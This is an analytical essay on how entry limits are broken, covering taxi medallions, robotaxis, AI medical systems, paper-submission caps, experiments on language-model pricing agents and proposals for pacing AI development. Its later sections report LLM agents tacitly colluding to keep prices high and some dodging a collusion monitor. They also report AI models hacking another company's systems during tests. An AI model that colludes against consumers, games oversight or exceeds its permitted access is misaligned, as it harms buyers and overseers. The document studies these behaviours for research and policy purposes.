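Uber and the other ride-hailing apps, which reached New York from about 2012, did not need medallions. A medallion gives a taxi the exclusive right to pick up street hails in most of Manhattan and at the city's airports. Taxis had once taken radio bookings too, but by 1987 the city had made them remove their radios and leave pre-arranged trips to other cars. These included black cars, which mostly served business customers who booked ahead and rarely paid cash. App customers also book ahead, even if only by a few minutes, and pay without cash. The city therefore regulated the apps' cars as black cars, whose number it did not limit.

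A driver without a medallion who picks up a street hail in midtown breaks the rule. New York issued 2,056 summonses for illegal street hails in the 2022 fiscal year and 1,058 in 2025, according to Drepaul's *Report on the Fiscal 2027 Preliminary Plan* (2026). If more drivers break the rule, the city can hire more inspectors or raise the fine, but neither would stop a driver who operates legally under a different category of licence. To stop that driver, the city has to change the law, and by the time there are enough newcomers to worry about, their customers and workers will oppose the change.

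In 2015 the mayor and city council tried and failed to cap the number of for-hire vehicles, a licence category that includes black cars. There were then about 60,000 of them. When the council paused new licences in 2018, there were about 130,000, nearly ten for every medallion. Taxis were making 296,000 trips a day, down from 485,000 in 2014, and cars booked through the apps were making 600,000. The limit on taxis had never been repealed and few people had broken it, but it no longer limited the total number of cars carrying paying passengers.

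The pause came too late to restore the taxis' position, and it limits the number of cars but not the number of trips. Trips with the big apps still rose by 4.9% in the year to December 2025, according to a licence review by the TLC (2026), the city's taxi regulator. AutoMarketplace, a trade newsletter, counted 2,971 of the 13,587 medallions in storage. The cost of a wheelchair-accessible car, which owners needed to bring a medallion back into service, may have deterred some of them. But medallions still sell for $100,000, so buyers must expect the exclusive right to street hails to keep earning something.

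### Whether the apps or the lenders broke the price

Between early 2014 and January 2018, the price of a medallion fell by about 84%, while taxi trips fell by 39%. Profits can fall faster than trips because a taxi's insurance and loan payments stay the same, and buyers may have expected further declines. Another explanation is that the 2014 price was never realistic. Brian Rosenthal of the New York Times won a Pulitzer Prize for showing how lenders had profited from predatory loans to drivers, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Brian M. Rosenthal of The New York Times*. One driver with an income of about $30,000 a year signed a loan that required him to pay $1.7 million. The think tank R Street, in *NYC's Taxi Medallion Crisis is a Case Study in Government Malfeasance*, quotes the investigation's finding that nearly all the hundreds of industry veterans interviewed thought the loans would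 have caused a collapse even without ride-hailing.

The Task Force accepted that both competition and a bubble could have contributed to the fall in medallion prices. Risky lending may well explain why the price went above $1 million, but it explains less well why medallions still sell for less than a tenth of that more than a decade later. If a bubble were the only cause, the price should have settled by then at a level based on what a taxi earns. *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that the average yellow cab driver takes home between $40,000 and $58,000 a year before tax.

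### How much more productive the apps were

Cramer and Krueger (2016), in *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business*, compared how much of their working time taxi drivers and drivers for UberX, Uber's basic service, spent with a paying passenger. UberX drivers had a passenger about half the time in all five cities studied. For taxi drivers, the figure ranged from 32% in Boston to nearly half in New York. In Los Angeles, where the taxi data covered miles instead of hours, UberX drivers had a passenger for 64.2% of their miles and taxi drivers for 40.7%.

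Averaged over the five cities, UberX drivers' utilization rate was 38% higher than taxi drivers'. Cramer and Krueger calculate that UberX drivers could therefore charge 28% less than taxis and take in the same revenue per hour. They suggest that utilization was higher because the app matched drivers and passengers better, Uber's many cars put one closer to each customer, and its drivers could work when demand was high. Taxi rules also contributed, since in many places a taxi that drops someone off outside its own jurisdiction has to drive back empty.

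Uber supplied its own figures, and Krueger had earlier co-written a paper that Uber commissioned. The taxi figures are mostly from 2013 and the Uber figures from 2015. Cramer and Krueger think this probably makes taxis look better, because taxis faced less competition in 2013. In Seattle, the share of taxi miles with a passenger fell from 45.7% in 2013 to 32.6% in 2014, perhaps because of Uber.

New York had almost no productivity gap by this measure, since Manhattan is so dense that an empty taxi soon finds a passenger. Yet medallion owners there lost a million dollars per permit. The apps had other advantages, including prices quoted in advance and investors who covered their losses, but they won mainly by putting more cars on the road, because the limit did not cover them. An entrant that can avoid a limit altogether does not need to be much more productive than the producers who keep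 to it.

### What it took to keep Uber out of Denmark

Denmark stopped Uber from using drivers without taxi permits. Uber started in Copenhagen in 2014, and the authorities treated its service as illegal taxi driving from the start. They prosecuted individual drivers, using records of Uber's payments obtained from the Netherlands, where Uber had its European headquarters. In 2018 the Danish Supreme Court upheld fines on four drivers, the largest of them 486,500 kroner, or about $76,000. Uber had already withdrawn in April 2017, when parliament was adopting a law that required every car carrying paying passengers to have a taximeter and seat sensors.

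Enforcement was easier than it had been for ribbons because taxi rides can't be produced abroad and smuggled in. The driver and car have to be in Copenhagen, where the police can find them, and the app records every trip. Even so, the state needed several years, help from another country and fines large enough to ruin a driver to enforce the limits.

The same reform also phased out Denmark's cap on the number of taxi permits but kept the rule that a driver must have one. Uber returned in 2025, sending its customers to licensed taxis. The Danish case therefore shows that a government can make a better-equipped entrant take out a licence. It is weak evidence on whether the cap could have lasted, because parliament removed it.

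### Taxis without drivers

Driverless taxis are harder to introduce under an existing category, because most traffic and taxi laws assume that somebody is driving. Their makers therefore usually need a government's permission to start. The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It was open to the public in 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone could now ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

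California has let Waymo grow the most. Its cars completed 1,528,823 rides there in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In August the state regulator approved an expansion to 18 counties.

Waymo's advantage comes from saving the driver's pay rather than from keeping its cars full, though it still needs staff to help the cars remotely about four times for every 100 rides. In the third quarter, 47.9% of its miles in California had no rider. It therefore had passengers for about 52% of them, which is above the old figure for Los Angeles taxis but well below the one for UberX. An empty mile takes up a driver's time, but Waymo pays only for electricity and wear, so it can afford more of them. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may simply have grown ahead of demand.

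New York City has kept Waymo from carrying passengers. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed commercial pilots in the state outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan a month later. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes the outcome to Mayor Zohran Mamdani, labour unions and the taxi lobby. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that Waymo spent $1.1 million lobbying in the state in the first half of the year. Over the same period Uber and a group it backed spent $13.8 million, mostly to change car insurance law, and won two of the three changes they wanted.

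This looks like the auction described earlier, in which a ruler supports whoever pays most. But Uber wanted something different from Waymo and faced different opponents, so comparing the two companies cannot show that Waymo lost because it spent too little. App drivers, who once got around the taxi limits, are now defending a limit on driverless cars. They also have votes, which a company cannot match with money as easily as it can match advertising. Those votes seem to have been decisive in Massachusetts. Labour groups there, including the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 people, objected to a provision that would have legalised driverless ride services, and the state dropped it (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, citing the Boston Globe).

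In New York, too, old rivals are cooperating more. In October the taxi drivers' union, Uber and a hedge fund that owns more than 2,000 medallions jointly asked for a public health fund for drivers, as Nessen and Khalifeh report. Waymo is also trying again to win state support for self-driving cars. In September a group it backs began a campaign with former officials, including a former head of the state's motor vehicle department, according to Jefferson's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (2026).

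Safety is the most respectable reason for keeping robotaxis out of New York, but the evidence for it is getting weaker. In July, researchers at Hunter College claimed that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles, but they retracted the study after Waymo pointed out errors. Their revised version found that Waymo had 62% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. If opposition continues anyway, it will be harder to describe the rule as anything other than a limit on entry.

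Tesla may have found another category that the permit rules don't cover. Its Cybercabs, which carry passengers without a driver in three other states, appeared in Manhattan and Brooklyn in the summer of 2026 with a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat. The city's transportation department said that Tesla needed no permit because it was not testing an "autonomous" system, according to *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026). Waymo had gone through a long approval process to test its cars in the city. Tesla cannot sell driverless rides this way, but it can gather experience on the city's streets while others wait for approval.

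### Medicine without a doctor

Doctors have a stronger legal monopoly than taxi owners, since every American state makes it an offence to practise medicine without a licence. The number of training places also limits how many people can get a licence. Utah has let an AI system do a small part of the work reserved for doctors. In 2024 the state set up an office that can exempt a company from particular state rules for a trial period, and in January 2026 it announced an exemption agreement with the start-up Doctronic. Doctronic's system could renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for a fee of $4, without a doctor approving each renewal.

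The exemption covered only renewals, not new prescriptions, and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Doctors also had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Politico reported that before the trial, the company gave the state its own comparison of 500 urgent-care cases, in which its system chose the same treatment as doctors 99.2% of the time. That comparison did not test prescription renewals, and agreement with doctors does not prove that patients do well.

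A diagnostic system for diabetic eye disease examines photographs of the back of the eye and decides whether the patient needs a specialist, without a doctor reading the images. A state would let only a licensed person do this work, but the system entered under rules for equipment when the federal Food and Drug Administration authorised it as a medical device in 2018. The apps entered as black cars in a similar way, but the makers of the diagnostic system had to prove that it worked. In their trial of 900 patients, led by its inventor, Michael Abràmoff, the system flagged 87% of those with the disease and cleared 91% of those without it.

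In a later trial, Risa Wolf of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an immediate AI eye examination or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group within six months. In another trial, at a clinic in Bangladesh, Abràmoff and colleagues found that specialists completed about 40% more patient visits per hour when the AI screened patients first.

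Eye specialists had less to lose than taxi owners. Many of the extra patients would otherwise have had no examination, and those with the disease still needed a specialist to treat it. A licensed group can accept a machine that brings it customers. Prescription renewals are a harder case, because a doctor who no longer sees a patient for a renewal may lose the fee for the visit.

### Two papers a month

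Total output is the number of producers multiplied by how much each one makes. New York limited the number of taxis, while the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals review them, limited each person to two submissions a month from 1 October 2026. arXiv called the cap a stopgap response to AI in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions nevertheless rose from 40,363 in September to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*.

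Suppose 15,000 people submit one paper each in a month, 4,000 submit two, and 1,000 enthusiasts with AI tools submit ten. That makes 33,000 papers. A cap of two cuts the enthusiasts' output from 10,000 papers to 2,000 and the total to 25,000. But if AI also lets 8,000 people who would not otherwise have finished a paper submit one each, the total returns to 33,000 without anyone breaking the cap. First-time submitters need an endorsement from an established author, but nobody limits how many newcomers get one. Co-authors can also take turns submitting, so a team of four could submit eight papers a month.

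At the new limit, 21,076 people could have produced all of October's submissions. The cap probably restrains a few very productive users, the closest equivalent here to the weaver with the better loom, but it does not restrain a large number of people who each become slightly more productive. If the cap is meant to stop a few people from taking up most of the moderators' time, it may be working, but it cannot hold total submissions steady.

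One month's figures can't show whether the cap reduced submissions, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, which means growth of about 2.9% a month. If that trend had continued, October would have had about 41,500 papers, only about 600 fewer than it did. October also has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by just 1%. Conference deadlines also affect monthly totals, and some authors may have submitted papers early to avoid the cap, which would have made September unusually high. A better test would track the number of submitters and the papers per submitter over several months.

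STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has a cap that is stricter in one respect. For the 2027 edition, each author may appear on at most five submissions, so a paper counts against every author's limit and co-authors cannot take turns submitting. The conference's public list still had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions. If every paper had three authors, 999 people at the limit could have written all of them. The cap would have restricted the total only if a small group had been writing most of the papers.

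The organisers also require a video in which an author explains each paper. They adopted the rules because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and understanding many papers is harder than generating them. But preparing five videos is not much of an obstacle to someone who wants five papers in a leading conference.

A conference can fix its total output however many papers it receives, because it decides how many to accept. But reviewers have to read the submissions first. A cap on submissions would protect them, but the organisers would then have to ration places before knowing which papers were good, and authors without a place could post their work somewhere without a limit.

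## Whether AI agents keep or break agreements with one another

In every case so far, people decided whether to keep to a limit, even where AI did the extra work. Some companies now leave decisions of this kind to AI. For example, Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares (*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*). Researchers have tested how AI agents make such decisions in simulated markets. In most of these experiments, each agent runs one firm, is told to earn as much profit as it can, sees what happened in earlier rounds and cannot talk to the others. So if prices stay above the competitive level, the agents are holding back without an agreement.

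### From two sellers to five

The main experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* had copies of an open DeepSeek model sell similar products that cost $1 each to make, for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents did not know how demand depended on price. With two sellers, competition would give a price of about $1.47, and a monopolist would charge about $1.92. Two agents prompted to be patient, with a discount factor of 0.95, settled at $1.80, while two prompted to consider only the current round charged $1.47. The experimenters then changed one feature at a time and ran each version ten times.

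| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| One unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| An agent and a simple learning algorithm | $1.51 to $1.58 | 2 to 8% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 46% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 23% |
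| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 15% |

The last three percentages differ from the published 36%, 11% and 3% because they compare each market with its own competitive price. The published figures use the competitive price for two sellers throughout, but that price falls as sellers join, to about $1.33 with four. On the corrected measure, five agents still charged noticeably more than the competitive price, although their prices never settled.

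Restraint weakened when one agent had more information than its rival, but not when one was a larger model. In a typical run with unequal information, the agent that could see its rival's prices kept its own about five cents lower and took the extra customers. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion took 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two equal models, but ended at almost the same price as that pair. The larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented. Once the smaller model had settled at $1.80 to $1.85, the larger one dropped to $1.75 and won more customers without starting a price war.

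### Four models and one index

Prices alone can mislead, because a price can also be too high to be profitable. Economists therefore often use a collusion index based on profit:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when firms earn what they would in open competition and 1 when they earn as much as a perfect cartel. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used it to compare the cheapest model from each of four companies in markets with four firms. Each firm in these markets earns about 0.08 a round in competition and 0.20 in a cartel, so an average profit of 0.14 gives an index of 0.5. Lee tested 11 combinations: four in which a single model ran every firm, six in which two models ran two firms each, and one in which all four models ran one firm each. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

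When all four firms used the same model, the index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT firms scored below zero because their average price drifted to 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and they lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have in competition. Firms also overpriced in four of the 20 Gemini runs, where all of them opened at 3.00 and stayed there. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, though each was earning less than half its competitive profit.

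On average, models were slightly worse at holding back together in mixed markets than in single-model ones, with an index of 0.31 compared with 0.40, but the difference could easily be chance. Gemini and Claude together had the highest index, 0.92, while the market with all four models had an index of 0.02. The effects for individual pairs are uncertain, since none remains significant after a correction for testing seven mixtures.

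Price stability depended much more clearly on whether GPT took part. Prices settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT and in only 11 of 100 with it. The simple learning algorithm in the DeepSeek experiments had much the same effect as GPT, because it kept changing its price whatever the other agent did. A seller can evidently disrupt the others' restraint without being more capable than they are.

### Who holds back and who profits

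Gemini did the most to raise prices in Lee's mixed markets, but it earned the least of the three models that colluded. When it shared a market with DeepSeek, its firms charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek's charged 1.79. That six-cent gap gave the DeepSeek firms an index of 0.87 and the Gemini firms 0.59. The gap lasted because, after round 30, Gemini firms lowered their prices only 22% of the time in the round after a rival undercut them. Lee compares this to the model by d'Aspremont and colleagues, in which outsiders earned more than the cartel's members. The models' ranking will probably change with their next versions and might also change with a different prompt.

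The firms in these markets all had the same costs. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) gave firms different costs and let them choose how much to produce, which is closer to a capacity limit. Five GPT-4 agents ran firms with competitive market shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and the larger firms had lower costs. Each agent also decided how much to invest in reducing its firm's costs.

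In all three runs, the four larger firms produced less than they would have in open competition, and the smallest produced more. The average price was 12 to 32% above the competitive level. All the firms gained, and the smallest earned more than twice its competitive profit. The defector was therefore the least productive firm, which was too small to affect the price much and could sell freely while the others limited their output.

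The low-cost firms could do more to end the restraint. When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the largest firm's agent with a program that only maximised each round's profit, the price fell towards the competitive level. When they replaced the two largest, it fell almost all the way, and the remaining agents gave up most of their restraint, producing closer to their competitive amounts. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a more productive defector. But the programs competed from the first round, so the test does not show how long an established limit would have lasted.

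Investing the maximum was the best choice in 99.8% of decisions, so an agent that always did so without thinking would have looked just as skilled as the agents in the study, which invested almost exactly the right amount. Their investment is therefore weak evidence that they could optimise, though it is one reason Deshpande and Jacobson think the low output was deliberate.

### Would the agents punish a defector?

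A high price may last because every seller fears retaliation, or because no seller has tried to undercut the others. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) distinguishes these explanations by copying a running market and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, usually by 10%. It then compares the rival's next moves with those in the original market. Both markets used the same random draws wherever possible, so later differences between them came mainly from the cut.

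Of nine pricing agents that were prompted but not specially trained, only GPT-5.2 punished the price cut. It matched the cut in full, whereas a seller maximising only its current profit would have matched about 37% of it. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The agents' writing was a poor guide to their behaviour. Some open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

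Tran and Yu also trained small models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it more. A model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep charging twice its cost. Two copies of it earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but neither reacted when the other cut its price by 10%, so the cut was profitable. A model trained against a rival that often cheated also charged twice its cost and earned almost the same with a copy of itself, but it matched price cuts. In four of nine such training runs, a 10% cut lost money. Cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, even when the rival matched them.

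An observer who saw only prices and profits could not have told these two kinds of agent apart, but a defector would soon notice the difference. The three DeepSeek agents settled on $2.00, which was both twice their cost and the monopoly price for a market with three sellers. They may have calculated the monopoly price or simply chosen a round number.

If AI agents hold back out of habit, a limit among them could last longer than the theory predicts, because a member whose costs fall may not reconsider its output. The limit could also collapse sooner once a member tests it. In Lee's markets, about a third of the Gemini firms and two fifths of the Claude firms never changed their price after round 30, but no change in their costs gave them a reason to.

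### How few defectors it takes

A theoretical result suggests that even agents that punish defectors may be unable to keep the price up. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) considers N sellers of an identical product that costs nothing to make. The highest possible price is 1, and the seller with the lowest price gets all the customers. At first, all the sellers use AI agents and charge 1, and none would gain by changing its agent's strategy. Then one seller goes back to setting prices by hand, using a simple rule that learns from experience. The rule eventually earns about as much as the best single price would have.

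If the lowest-earning seller defects, the average price falls to at most about (1 + ln N)/N, which is 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred. The result is similar if the defector is any seller who was earning no more than the median. A typical seller gets only about 1/N of the shared revenue, so it stays in the arrangement only if the others' punishment would leave it earning no more than that outside. The others can keep a learning seller's earnings that low only by charging low prices themselves, so the agents' own threats bring the price down.

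With M defectors, the price is at most about M/e^(M−1), whatever the other sellers do. This limit is about 0.74 with two defectors and below 0.1 with five.

Both results depend on strong assumptions. If the sellers offered slightly different products, a small price cut would not win every customer. The result with a single defector also requires the agents to fix their strategies in advance. Collina and colleagues show that if the agents can adapt to the defector, the price can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are. It can also stay high when the defector was already the highest earner. A more productive member of an agreement would often be a high earner, so the theorem applies least well to that kind of defector. It is better evidence that an ordinary seller with no cost advantage can break a collusive price.

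### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules could stop agents from colluding. Two firms each chose how much of two goods to make, and they usually colluded by each taking over one good. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the firms in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each set of rules. Without rules, half the runs ended in severe collusion. A ban in the prompt reduced this only to 44%, and GPT-5 Mini on average colluded more with the ban than without it.

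In the remaining runs, a monitoring program read the published quantities and penalized signs of collusion. After a warning, a firm lost 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then all of it, and it could also be shut out of the market for several rounds. Severe collusion fell to 5.6%, but 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty, so the agents did not comply from the start.

The size of this effect is hard to judge because the program looked for specialised firms and concentrated markets, the same two signs the experimenters used to measure collusion. Some agents may have learned to avoid those signs. Firms can also specialise without limiting output. In the earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues that this one repeated, firms often divided the market, each settling at about 80 units of the good it made cheaply and 5 of the other. Together they produced about 85 units of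 each good, more than the roughly 73 expected under open competition with that experiment's demand and costs.

Written instructions against collusion sometimes work. In a smaller test in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. When the prompt told them to avoid collusion, they charged $1.04, barely above their cost of $1 and 29% below the competitive price. The same model did not follow the ban in the two-good market. Perhaps an agent can more easily recognise a high price as collusion than a division of markets, or perhaps the wording made the difference. The instruction was also rather crude, because it pushed prices far below the competitive level.

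A capacity limit needs the opposite rule, one that penalises an agent for producing too much, but a similar monitor could enforce it. The two-firm example shows roughly how large the penalty would have to be. If the firm with a cost of 10 lost 35% of its competitive profit every round, it would still have 1,040, more than the 900 from its old quota, and would leave the agreement. If it lost 75%, it would have only 400 and would stay, provided the monitor always caught it overproducing and it could not move its production elsewhere.

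### The missing experiment

In most of these studies, a "better" agent is a larger or different model, not a firm with lower production costs. Deshpande and Jacobson's firms did have unequal costs from the start, but none could pull further ahead because each firm's investment was capped and lost its effect after one round. Most of the agents chose prices instead of output, none had an agreed quota, and no stronger rival entered partway through. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list the lack of entry and exit as a limitation of their work. The agents were also mostly small, cheap or fairly old models.

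No published experiment seems to combine quotas, a fall in one agent's costs, free entry and side payments. The two-firm market described earlier would be a good starting point because theory gives clear predictions for it. Each of the two agents would have a cost of 40, a quota of 15 units and instructions to use a discount factor of 0.95. They would see each other's output and could exceed their quotas, with no penalty except the other's reaction. After 100 rounds, one agent's cost would fall. In half the runs, the agents could also pay each other.

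| New unit cost of one agent | Total output predicted with the old quotas and no payments | Total output under the most profitable deal with payments |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (no change) | 30 | 30 |
| 38 | 30 | 31 |
| 35 | 41.7 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 45 |

At a cost of 35, the efficient agent would gain only about 19 a round by leaving, while its partner would lose about 114. The partner could therefore pay the efficient agent to stay, and the original limit of 30 units would stay in place. At a cost of 10, the partner could not afford a payment large enough to preserve the old quotas.

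Testing free entry would need separate runs. Halfway through the experiment, a third agent with a cost of 10 and enough capacity for 5 units would join, and it could spend its profits on more capacity. The experimenters could then see whether the two members cut their output to make room, offer the newcomer a quota or abandon the limit. Some runs should also let the agents negotiate. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared trading sessions with and without messages between sellers. Messages alone may not achieve much, though. When Tran and Yu let trading agents send one message a round, the agents mostly proposed acting together, but none threatened to punish a defector or responded to one.

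The main result would be the number of rounds between the cost cut, or the newcomer's arrival, and the point at which total output rises clearly above 30. An agent that keeps its quota at a cost of 35 without being paid is probably following a habit, and the experimenters could check this by forcing a breach in a copy of the market. They should also change which model runs which firm, since Lee found large differences between models, and repeat some runs with every amount of money multiplied by ten. If the agents are responding to incentives, multiplying the amounts should not change how much they produce.

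Testing four cost levels, each with and without payments and with and without entry, would take 16 versions of the experiment. With 20 runs of each version and 200 rounds per run, the agents would make about 144,000 decisions, compared with 176,000 in Lee's experiment. Twenty runs per version would be enough to detect only fairly large differences, but the predicted jump from 30 units to 41.7 when the cost falls from 38 to 35 is large.

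## Whether limits on AI development could be monitored and enforced

Companies that build AI agents now talk about limiting their own work. They expect AI to take over much of the research behind new AI systems, and some fear that development will then move too fast for anyone to check the results. The basic reason for restraint, according to Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is that making AI safe takes time, and developers may not have enough of it at each stage. People in the industry call such a limit "pacing the frontier", which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes to mean controlling when developers in a given territory build AIs above a specified level of capability.

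### What the companies have offered

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause on its own, whatever its competitors did. Its earlier policy had required it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

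The policy retained two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it has contained it at least as well. Neither promise applies when several developers are close together and one of them is careless, which is probably when a limit would matter most.

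In June, Anthropic made a broader offer. *When AI builds itself* says that if developers could verify one another's restraint, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided others at or near the frontier did so too. The company is predicting its own behaviour, which is weaker than making a promise. A pause would also require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and an agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

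The statement "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. In it, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies ask the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They propose no ceiling and don't ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces the text and an early signature count, which included about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. SpaceX's AI business, xAI, was absent. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy expert who had talked to many signers and said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

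Two of the companies then paused some training unilaterally. OpenAI stopped for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). So companies can hold back despite competition, at least for a few weeks after a scare. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that these decisions were ad hoc and that the industry needed pacing that others could predict and verify.

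On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. State legislators had made a similar request nine days earlier, urging the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

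### How a safety limit differs from a cartel

Cartel members limit output to raise the price, and they can see the extra profit every month. Parties to a safety limit hold back to avoid a shared danger. Because that danger also threatens anyone who breaks the limit, a defector has a reason to stop that a cheating cartel member does not. The strength of that reason depends on how much danger one defector adds.

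Suppose five companies are developing AI, and a disaster would cost each of them $1,000 billion. A company that races while the others hold back gains customers and a strategic lead worth $100 billion, and one that holds back while the others race loses $100 billion. If all five race, nobody gains a lead, but the chance of disaster is 20%. The table shows one company's expected result, in billions of dollars, under two assumptions about where that 20% risk comes from.

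| What the companies do | Each company that races adds 4 percentage points | One company racing is enough to create the full 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the others hold back | 60 | −100 |
| All race | −200 | −200 |
| It holds back, the others race | −260 | −300 |

In the first column, each of the five does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all five would be better off if they all held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the industry's position in those terms. Cartels face the same basic problem. The shared danger reduces this problem but does not remove it.

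In the second column, a company wants to hold back as long as the others do. It needs to be sure that no other company is racing in secret, because if one is, it would do better to race too. Nobody has to punish it to make it hold back, so verification could largely replace the fines and price wars that cartels use to enforce their agreements. If the companies believe they are in this position, Anthropic's offer to stop when others verifiably stop makes sense.

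A productivity advantage can break the limit even in the second column. A company whose better methods would let it gain 250 by going ahead has an expected result of 50 from racing, so it leaves the agreement. Believing that its own work is safer can also lead a company to leave. If it would gain only 100, but believes its careful work carries an 8% chance of disaster instead of 20%, it expects to gain 20. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each company might believe it is more careful than its competitors and therefore keep going.

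The danger also falls mostly on people who have no say in the decision. If a disaster would harm the rest of the world a hundred times as much as the company, the table would include none of the harm to the rest of the world. Governments therefore have a reason to impose a limit even when the companies would not agree to one.

Like a defector from a cartel, a defector from a safety limit can take business from those who comply, because customers and armies that want a better model will buy it from whoever continues. But the AI defector is harder to detect and punish. A cartel member has to sell its extra output to profit from it, so its rivals eventually notice, while an AI company can train a model in secret and use it only for its own research. The others can respond by racing again, but that brings back the danger for them as well. A cartel can also survive a breach because its members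 expect to keep dealing with each other, so the threat of later retaliation helps keep them in line. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a few months of secret work might create a lead that the others never close, and that threat would then be little deterrent.

### What an inspector could see

Advanced chips are the easiest part of AI development to control, because few companies can make them. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company has a near monopoly on advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML has one on the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make them. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply of new chips without inspecting AI companies. Guilds had no similar means of control, because any competent carpenter could build a loom.

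Controls on new chips would not affect those already in use, which keep working for years. China also makes its own AI chips, though they are less advanced. The chip industry would lose sales, and Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, dissented two days before Amodei's essay appeared (Parekh 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*).

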